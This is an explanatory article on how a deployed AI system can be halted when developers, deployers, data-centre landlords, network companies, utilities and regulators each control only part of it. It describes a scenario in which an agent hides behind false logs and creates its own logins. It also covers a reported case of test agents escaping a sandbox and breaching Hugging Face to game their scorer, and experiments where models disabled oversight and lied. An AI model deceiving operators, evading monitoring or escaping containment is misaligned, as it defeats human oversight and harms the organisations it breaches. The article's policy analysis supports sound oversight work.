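# Halting a deployed AI system when control is split among developers, cloud providers, regulators and states

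## The parts of a deployed AI system and who can stop each

Halting a deployed AI system means stopping or limiting a system that people already use, rather than delaying its release. A halt can range from suspending one customer's account to cutting the electricity to a data centre. Halting a system is often difficult because several companies are each responsible for part of it. One trained the model, another built a product on it, another owns the machines, and others supply the network connections and power. Regulators may have powers over only some of these companies, particularly when the companies are in different countries.

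*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes an invented case in which different parties control different parts of the system. A developer licenses one of its most capable models to a mid-sized firm for private use. The model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them and enough computing power can run) are closed, meaning that the developer has not published them. The firm fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations and builds it into an AI agent, a model with tools and accounts that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent runs on capacity that the firm leases in a colocation data centre, where a landlord rents space, electricity and connections to many tenants. The licence governs what the firm may build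 and sell, but the developer keeps no operational control over the fine-tuned agent or the machines.

Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more logins for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, and soon nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It starts collecting payments that it presents as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people defending against it. The firm's monitoring shows none of this because the agent gives the firm false logs.

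Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate danger. In a civilisational emergency, officials might override legal and organisational obstacles, but in this case the obstacles would remain, and the agent runs on hardware that someone could in principle find. They are concerned with loss of control, a term they take from the research organisation RAND for situations in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system. They distinguish it from misuse and ordinary breakdown because those have an owner whom an authority can order to act. Their own case does not quite fit that distinction, because the firm owns the agent and an authority could presumably order the firm to act too, once someone knew that there was something to stop and whom to call.

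### What there is to stop

A model by itself can do very little. When a user asks it to send an email, the model produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how dangerous systems are halted, bases much of its analysis on this division. If a model produces text resisting its own shutdown, that text has no effect unless the program executes it. The program is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it, such as revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account, or cutting a connection.

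People in the industry call this program the harness. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* (2026), Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says a harness can switch models. If OpenAI cuts the connection, the harness calls Anthropic's model, then one from Google or xAI, then a Chinese one. Since a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet, Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a halt. That conclusion is too strong for most agents, because a harness that calls a company's model ordinarily needs an account with that company, and the company can close it. No account is needed if the harness runs its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody may download, but it then needs machines powerful enough to run the model. For the licensed agent in the Brown case, switching models would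 also mean losing the fine-tuning that made it good at breaking in.

The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, normally manages the accounts and tools. It decides what the program may log into and can revoke that access. In the Brown case, the firm has this control only over the logins it created.

Perez notes that the program and the model ordinarily run on servers belonging to different firms. The deployer, or a cloud company it pays, runs the program, which sends requests over the internet to the model provider's servers. The provider can stop responding to these requests. Private licensing removes this option. The firm in the Brown case holds the weights and runs the model on capacity it leases itself, so the developer cannot switch off that copy. Such copies are also hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues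 point out that the sites able to run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it.

The servers depend on processors, a network and a power supply. Perez assigns control of the processors to the chip maker or a regulator, but this control is mostly a future possibility, because export controls govern who may acquire advanced chips and do not apply to chips already running. Many companies own parts of the network, including the data centre's landlord, the transit providers that carry traffic between networks, and the internet exchanges where networks meet. A utility supplies electricity through equipment that the data-centre operator manages.

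Perez lists six places where someone can halt an AI system (the model, the program's connections to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the processors and the power supply) and says that the list is incomplete. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been communicating through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Closing that channel, which is not on Perez's list, would have been another way to interfere with them.

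### What each halt disrupts

MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, offers a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this can hardly apply to credentials the customer doesn't know about, which are the ones that matter in the Brown case.

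Larger halts also leave gaps, which Perez describes site by site. If the model is stopped from producing output, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If one tool is cut off, the program may retry, switch to another tool or find another route. If the program's server is shut down, someone, or the program's own automation, can restart it elsewhere, and the model stays available to its other users. Cutting the electricity stops only what runs at that site, and it may corrupt logs that investigators would need.

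Halting the agent at any of these places does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages and completing payments. In the Brown case, the agent would also leave logins at a few hundred organisations, each of which would have to find and cancel them.

The harm to bystanders varies just as much. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the actors whom a law might target into seven groups: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, deployers, enabling platforms and end users. It treats interventions closer to chip making as blunter. The map covers legislation in general, so it includes actors such as data suppliers, who have nothing left to switch off once the model exists. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds fine and coarse options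 at every level. A network company can block one internet address or cut the links between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the entire site.

Both views can be right, because how precisely a party can target a shutdown depends on what it knows. A landlord who knows which racks the firm rents can disconnect only those racks. A utility that sees the building as one large customer can only cut power to all of it, which shuts down every other tenant too.

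### The six-rung ladder

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting the power last because it is the costliest and least precise. For each response, they name who would have to act and what could go wrong.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
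| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could help but takes time |
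| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, any missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The first few ways of stopping the licensed agent all fail. The false logs prevent detection, nobody can revoke all of the agent's access because it created its own logins, and the terms of the licence leave the developer with no model to shut down. That leaves the landlord, then the network companies and the utility. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), a report on the white paper, explains that US grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial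 site.

Some of this has precedents. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents under test may be able to evade monitoring, and note that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about. The higher rungs rest on legal and technical reasoning about a scenario that nobody has yet faced in full.

Colgan and colleagues name four conditions that would move the shutdown decision up to the level of the power grid. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to, because the system acts on its own. The agent may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people involved may fail to agree in time that the system is out of control. Multiplying four small probabilities would be a mistake, because a capable agent could cause all four conditions itself, by deceiving or coercing the people who would order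 the shutdown or by compromising the computers that carry the order. Colgan and colleagues also acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

The ladder includes the deployer only at the first rung, for detection. Yet in the licensed-agent example, the firm is best placed to cancel the agent's known credentials and to stop the copy of the model that the firm runs. The ladder therefore fits a developer that serves its own model somewhat better than it fits a private licensee.

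CSET's scheme has no such default. Feldgoise and colleagues define intervention levels that run from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. At each level they identify the "intervention owners", the parties with technical control over a stopping mechanism and the ability to carry out a shutdown order. An intervention owner need not be the developer or own the technology. In the Brown case, the firm is the intervention owner for the program and the model, and the landlord is one for the building.

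A responder using the ladder would start at the bottom and climb, whereas Feldgoise and colleagues would have the responder begin with the incident. The responder would work out where it originates, which mechanism or combination of mechanisms would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check the result. Stopping someone who misuses a commercial model might require only an address filter or a restriction on access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may call for several broader measures at once, and so for more coordination. Starting with the incident seems better for the licensed agent, because two rungs of its ladder cannot work and a responder who tried the rungs in order would waste days. But this method depends heavily on knowing where the incident originates, and in this case the logs that should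 show that are false. The ladder is more useful as a list of what to expect when a measure fails.

### Ability, authority, evidence and standing

Knowing who owns a mechanism settles who can use it. Whether that party may use it, and on what grounds, are separate matters. Perez separates four dimensions of any stop:

- *Technical affordances*: what can be stopped, where, by whom, how fast, and with what damage on the side.
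- *Interruption authority*: who has the legal or institutional power to order or carry out the stop, under what conditions, and how others may contest it.
- *Epistemic triggers*: what evidence is enough to justify stopping.
- *Epistemic standing*: whose knowledge counts when people decide whether that evidence exists.

His simplest example is an escalator, where one person can hold all four. Anyone nearby can see the danger, reach the button and press it, without permission or expertise. Even there the stop can fail, as it did in February 2026, when riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He later died.

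Perez finds that with agentic AI, the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of a system, but none has the capacity or authority to stop all of it. The firm usually judges for itself whether there is enough evidence to stop the system, and the system may corrupt that evidence. The developer, deployer and users each know only part of the harm, and the law gives them no way to combine what they know.

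His dimensions apply to the Brown case roughly as follows. The entries on contracts are inferences from the facts of the case, because the correct entries would depend on the wording of the licence and the lease.

| Party | Ability to stop | Authority to stop | Evidence it holds | Weight of its knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None over this agent or its machines | At most, rights against the firm under the licence | Little; the model runs out of its sight | Considerable on the original model, less on the fine-tuned agent |
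| The firm (deployer) | Can stop its own program and model, and cancel the logins it knows of | Full, over its own system | False logs | The greatest: others look first to its account |
| Landlord of the data centre | Can disconnect the leased capacity | Whatever the lease or a court order allows | Little about what the agent does | Slight |
| Network companies and utility | Can cut connections or power, bluntly | Doubtful without an order | Almost none | Slight |
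| Breached organisations | Can lock the agent out of their own systems | Only over their own systems | Genuine, but each sees a fragment | Nobody elsewhere has a clear duty to act on it |
| Public authorities | Must work through the others | A court order, slowly; no swift lawful way to cut the power | Whatever the others report | Depends on those reports |

Only the firm has both the ability and the authority to stop the agent, but it has been deceived. The hospitals and utilities know something is wrong, but they can act only within their own organizations. The main obstacles at this stage are therefore evidence and standing. If a hospital could get its findings to the firm and the firm believed them over its own logs, the firm could shut down the agent on its leased machines that afternoon, though the stray logins would remain. The problem becomes the fully divided one Perez describes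 if the agent has used those logins to run copies of itself elsewhere, or if the firm refuses to listen.

Standing is the least familiar of the four and causes the most damage here. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that almost all of them depend on the regulated firm for the knowledge needed to stop a system. Aviation and railway regulators also rely on company knowledge, but they have built institutions that can test it. A rule that relies on the firm's own account fails badly when the AI agent writes the firm's records.

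Perez reviews experiments in which models disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them and denied it when questioned. He also warns that the scenarios are stylised, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that no one knows how often models behave this way in real use. The experiments make the false logs in the Brown case plausible, but they do not show that such conduct is common.

Someone may also be able to stop an agent without having the right to. In one documented incident, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez concludes that stop orders need authentication, and that the check must work independently of the agent so that the agent does not decide whether an order binds it.

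### Why "kill switch" misleads

Most public discussion, including the bills before the US Congress, uses the term "kill switch". Feldgoise and colleagues define it broadly as any means of rapidly shutting down a process that people believe is contributing to harm, which can be one blocked address or a combination of measures by several companies. The ordinary sense is narrower. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall (2026) that people usually picture one big switch that shuts off all the machines in a factory. He said that for AI this is more an aspiration than a reality.

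A developer that runs its own model for its own product has something like an off switch. The Brown firm would have one too, for the machines it leases, if it knew to use it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that when one company controls the servers, a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. He thought such local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but called a global halt almost impossible.

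Perez objects that the phrase makes stopping look like a mechanical act with only two outcomes, running and not running. A halt at one site may leave the work going at another, and someone must have decided beforehand who may order a halt and on what evidence. The image fits even heavy industry poorly. Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems, but operators bring a plant down in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause the explosion or leak they want to prevent.

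Vermeer doubted that whoever holds the switch will want to use it, although the phrase also suggests they will. Even if the switch were trivial to build, shutting down a system would cost the company money and let its competitors gain ground.

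## Whether a halt needs every party or only one, and how often harmful systems have been stopped

An AI system controlled by several parties may be very easy or very hard to stop. If each party can stop the whole system alone, every additional party makes a halt more likely. If each controls only one part, and the rest can run without it, they must all act, and a single refusal keeps the system running.

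Reliability engineers use cut sets to work out which combinations of component failures would stop a machine. The same idea can show which parties must act together to halt an AI system. Here, a minimal cut set is a group of parties who can stop the whole system together, but cannot if any one of them drops out. A system can have several such groups, and any one of them is enough to stop it.

The cut sets below are inferences from who holds the weights, the machines and the connections in each arrangement.

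| System | Cut sets | Who cannot stop it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A model that only its developer serves, on its own machines | The developer | Any one customer, who can end only its own use |
| A model that three cloud companies serve, each from its own copy | The developer, if it kept the technical means to withdraw every copy; otherwise all three cloud companies together | Any one cloud company |
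| The licensed agent in the Brown University case, while it runs only on leased machines | The firm; or the landlord; or all the network companies that connect the site, which would isolate the agent rather than switch it off | The developer; the utility, until backup power runs out |
| An open-weight model | Everyone who runs a copy, together | The original developer; any one host |

Whether a halt needs every party or only one depends on what counts as the system. If a customer builds an agent on a developer's model, either the customer or the developer can stop that agent, but only the developer can stop the model for everybody. If the agent can switch to rival models, the developer can no longer stop it alone, but the customer still can, as can all the model providers acting together.

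The number of parties needed to halt a system can also grow. Suppose the licensed agent has used its stray logins to start copies of itself at forty of the organisations it broke into. A complete halt would then require forty-one parties to act, and nobody would have a list of them.

Permission to halt a system can be even more divided than the ability to do so. Perez points out that even at a single site, different parties may hold the permissions that a lasting halt depends on. In that case, the means to stop the system exist, but no one party can use them.

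### The arithmetic for five parties

Suppose a halt is useful only if it comes within 23 hours. Five parties act independently, each taking ten hours on average, with the same chance of acting in every hour that passes. Each party then acts in time with probability 0.9.

If five parties each act independently with probability 0.9, a halt that needs all of them succeeds with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Raising that to 0.9 would require each party to reach about 0.98. If any one party is enough, the halt fails only when all five fail to act, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999. A halt that needs every party takes as long as the slowest one, while a halt that needs only one takes as long as the fastest.

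Letting any one party halt a system makes wrongful halts more likely. Suppose each of five parties independently makes a wrong decision to halt the system in 5% of years. If any one of them can stop it, a wrongful halt occurs in 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of years. If all five must agree, a wrongful halt almost never occurs.

| Who must act | Halt comes in time | Average time to halt | Years with a wrongful halt |
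|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 99.999% | 2 hours | 23% |
| Any three of the five | 99.1% | 7.8 hours | 0.1% |
| All five | 59% | 22.8 hours | Under 0.0001% |

Requiring any three of five companies to agree before a halt looks like by far the best compromise, but this rule is only possible when each company can shut down the whole system. If each company runs a separate copy, all five have to act, because two copies would keep running if only three companies stopped theirs.

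The 23% figure is a simple case of the problem named in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. The paper considers several parties, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone, and each of whom judges its value with some error. The step goes ahead as soon as the party that overrates it most decides to act, so it happens too often, especially in larger groups, even if nobody is reckless or selfish. The paper advises each party to give weight to what the others think before acting alone.

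How much this matters for halts depends on how much harm a mistaken halt would do. Losing a chatbot for an afternoon is a nuisance, but losing a system that a hospital relies on may hurt people. Transit authorities face the same trade-off, as Perez's escalator example shows. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalators' stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

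The 0.9 in these calculations is an assumption, and it may be too high. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation project on pilots whose approach to a runway is unstable. They have the means, authority and duty to abandon the landing, but they do so only about 3% of the time. If each of the five parties had only a 3% chance of acting, a halt that any one of them could carry out would still fail about 86% of the time.

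### When one failure causes another

Scholars of public administration have long made the case for having several parties who can each stop a system. Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that overlapping agencies, which reformers tend to see as waste, can make a government more reliable than any of its parts. The chance that all of them fail shrinks very quickly as their number rises, but only if they fail independently.

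The parties to a halt may well not fail independently. They may all rely on the same evidence, such as the false logs in the Brown case. They may share a supplier, so that when one login service goes down, none of them can revoke an account. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that failures can become correlated when institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision processes. An example would be five companies using the same AI model to watch for trouble.

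Even a modest shared cause of failure makes a halt that any one party can carry out much less reliable. Suppose each of the five parties still fails 10% of the time, but half of those failures come from a single cause that disables all of them at once. The halt that any one party can carry out then succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 99.999%, and adding more parties would not help. The halt that needs all five improves from 59% to about 72%, because the failures more often happen at the same time.

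Scott Sagan made a related case against extra guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He warned that a single cause can make several safeguards fail together, that guards who know others are on duty may leave the work to them, and that managers who believe they have a backup may take bigger risks. Similarly, a developer could monitor its customers less closely because cloud companies can cut them off.

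A halt also takes longer when the parties wait for one another. If all five parties in the earlier example must act, they finish in 22.8 hours on average when they start together and 50 hours when each waits for the one before it.

### Who makes the effort

A company's reliability is partly its own choice. It can pay for staff on call, rehearse a shutdown and keep a list of what runs where, or it can do none of this. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modelled this choice for computer systems that depend on the work of several people. Party *i* gains *v* if the system works and pays *c* for each unit of effort *x*, so with two parties its expected payoff is

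P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ

P is the probability of success, and F is the rule that combines the two efforts. F is the larger effort for what economists call a best-shot good, where the better effort decides the outcome, and the smaller effort for a weakest-link good, where the worse one does. To apply the model to halting an AI system, we have to read "the system works" as "the halt succeeds".

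In the best-shot case, Varian finds that only the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost makes any effort, and the other free rides. That party also does too little, because it counts only its own benefit. It may even be the wrong party, since a developer with its reputation at stake may do all the preparation when a cloud company could suspend the account more cheaply.

In the weakest-link case, where a halt needs every party, no party gains by doing more than the others. Each matches the others' effort up to a ceiling that depends on its own benefit and cost, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the halt is. That party could easily be a host or a network company, which would lose a paying customer and get little of the benefit. The more parties a halt needs, the more likely it is that one of them has very little reason to prepare. Zero effort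 by every party is also a stable outcome, because a party that prepares alone wastes its money.

Varian built on results that Jack Hirshleifer published in 1983. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, later tested those results on people who contributed one after another. Free riding was least common when the smallest contribution decided the outcome and most common when the largest did.

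Incentives work against the numerical advantage of needing only one party. If any one of five parties can halt a system, each has a reason to hope that another will do it, whereas a party whose refusal would block the halt has a reason to act. The riders who walked past the man trapped in the Somerville escalator were in the first situation, since any of them could have pressed the stop button. After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign urging riders to press it. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, though a single case cannot show that the campaign made the difference.

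Weakest-link theory is less reassuring when each party knows only its own costs. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best of the possible outcomes is then inefficient. Costs are probably private in most halts, since a cloud company is unlikely to tell its competitors what it would lose by dropping a customer.

Varian's model also bears on liability. If one party's effort is enough, making the party that can act at the lowest cost pay for everyone's losses produces the right amount of effort. That rule fails when every party must act, because a party that will be fully compensated for a failed halt loses nothing from the failure and so stops preparing, even though its effort is indispensable. Varian proposes a negligence rule instead, under which a court sets a standard of care and any party that falls below it pays. This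 gives some support to Perez's proposal that each party have a legal duty to keep its part stoppable, at least for systems that no single party can stop alone.

Sometimes a halt fails because too many parties can block it. Michael Heller described this pattern in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), which begins with Moscow shops that stood empty in the 1990s while traders sold from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several bodies held rights over each shop, and any of them could block its use. Similarly, a landlord able to disconnect a server rack alone in a minute may first want consent from the tenant, its own insurer and a court, so the decision can depend on four parties.

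### How often anyone has stopped a harmful system

Perez believes his is the first legal study of how often such halts happen. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near harms that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Its May 2026 edition holds 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set 80 aside to develop his questions and coded the other 1,400. He then dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

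Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents in the first round without access to each other's answers. For each incident, they read the database's summary and up to eight reports, then judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether stopping it had been feasible.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows.

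| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system, acting in real time | 32 |

The private decisions include Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, and the administrative orders include the US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The built-in cutoff, which comes closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, was the least common of the five mechanisms. Each stop was coded with only one mechanism, so the figures cannot show how many halts took several parties.

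Perez also seems to draw the line between a stop and a late response unevenly. His rules exclude withdrawals made after the harm is complete, so he records no stop for a security robot that ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, even though Uber acted after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

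### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and the technology in 126.

Perez counts a gap as legal when the means to stop a system existed but no authority could permit or compel their use, so the figure of 506 does not mean that in 506 cases nobody could lawfully switch the system off. A case in which an operator could have shut down its own system, but had no duty to, can be classed as either "available but unused" or "possible but absent". The two models' classifications differed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 cases. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez chose "available but unused", which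 counts against his own argument.

A second coding choice matters more. Perez made it a rule to class deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as legal gaps, because the main things missing were a duty to take the material down and a remedy that works across borders. He also recorded that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance, so a reader could reasonably call many of these gaps technical. To test part of this choice, he reversed the coding of 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the models. The legal share fell from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on which category he moved them to.

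That test does not cover the cases in which the models had applied the rule themselves. Both models' stated reasons included the rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting all 249 as technical would lower the legal share to 41%, and law would no longer be the main thing missing. Excluding them would make the legal share 67%. These figures support Perez's acknowledgment that the finding depends heavily on how one classifies these harms.

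The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems.

| Incidents with a stop possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
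| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez did not register this breakdown in advance and calls it exploratory. His agentic category also includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. The reversal is therefore good evidence about cars that could not detect a hazard, but weak evidence about agents like the one in the Brown case.

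Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because agentic systems are more dangerous or because people are more wary of them. Of the 120 agentic incidents, 82 were not stopped. Perez counts 35 of these in which a stop was possible but absent, which leaves 47 in which someone had a stop available and did not use it. His rule for close calls may inflate that last number. Still, it suggests that for agentic systems, failure to use an available stop was at least as common as the lack of one, as the best-shot models predict.

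Perez found only two systems that resisted being stopped. A Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 xAI's Grok chatbot kept raising an unrelated political subject after its operators first tried to correct it.

### How far to trust the coding

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. These scores are modest on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Perez replies that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. That is true, but the score for what stopped the system fell from 0.77 in his last pilot to 0.46 on the full set.

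He settled disagreements between the two models first by his own judgement, then by six fixed rules, and finally by defaulting to the answer less helpful to his thesis. He registered this procedure before applying it to the whole set, but after both models had finished and he had looked at their disagreements in 200 incidents. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 83%. The finding that most recorded incidents involved no stop therefore looks solid, even if one doubts the split between law and technology.

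Using two language models as coders adds redundancy, but as Landau's condition implies, both may make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 cases on which the models agreed and changed 5, so their agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. He had deliberately picked harder and more serious cases, so one cannot infer that a fifth of the whole set is wrong.

Public incident reports have limits that better coding could not remove. The database contains only what people noticed and reported, which favours visible harms such as deepfakes, and nobody knows what share of all incidents that is. If a company quietly suspends an account before anyone gets hurt, the event will probably never enter the database. Some near harms are included, but they are not labelled consistently. Perez's 20% therefore cannot replace the 0.9 in the arithmetic above. It is the share of reported failures that somebody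 stopped, and the chance that a company will act when it should may be much higher. The May 2026 edition also predates the attack on Hugging Face by two months, so the largest known case of AI agents acting together against an outside company is not among the 1,213.

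## Noticing the harm, tracing the system and deciding to act

OpenAI alone could have stopped all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because it had trained the models, was running the agents in its own internal tests and controlled the test environment. But it was Hugging Face that saw the harm, and it did not know whose agents they were, so it could only lock them out of its own systems. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

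### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two models could break into software. One was an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards for the test. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got round both restrictions through the shared store of software packages.

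*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation group METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did next. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that errors in the test had made impossible. They wanted to fool the program that scored their work and hoped that Hugging Face's private data would show them how that program worked.

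| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes its cyber tests |
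| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
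| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

It therefore took seven days from the cut-off to trace the attack. Perez puts the delay at four days, which is consistent with counting from Hugging Face's announcement.

Hugging Face's defence had protected the company but had not halted the agents at their source. The agents kept running during that week and turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first action to stop the tests. In that time, agents took control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, including keys to other systems.

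Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Responders had already worked out that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to get into the wider network. A week later, a different investigation led OpenAI to take the store offline, but the leaders of incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Others in the company knew enough to justify a longer halt, but that knowledge had not reached the people who could order one.

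OpenAI admits that it could have responded faster to some early signals. The admission is credible because it counts against the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked the rest of its account of how it decided to respond. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and investigation process from their review.

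### The Medicare portal

The delay was much longer when OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's awareness | 44 to 74 days, depending on the day in August |
| From OpenAI's awareness to telling the government | 10 to 40 days |
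| From the access to telling the government | 84 days |

Better monitoring could have shortened the first interval. The second began after OpenAI knew about the access, so only a faster decision to tell the government could have shortened it. The access came 23 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the access immediately, it would have had another reason to stop its agents before July.

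### Tracing a system to its owner

The two companies solved the Hugging Face case partly by luck. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in somebody else's online account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two because the attacker had used them. That was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

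Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, an isolated computer for running programs. But the agents had worked through other people's accounts and ordinary public web services, so the logs did not show who was operating them. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know whether the agents were using a company's hosted model or an open-weight one, so it did not know whether any provider could cut them off.

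Hugging Face also first tried to analyse the logs with other companies' commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. A hospital with no such model ready would probably take longer to gather the evidence that a developer or host would want before acting.

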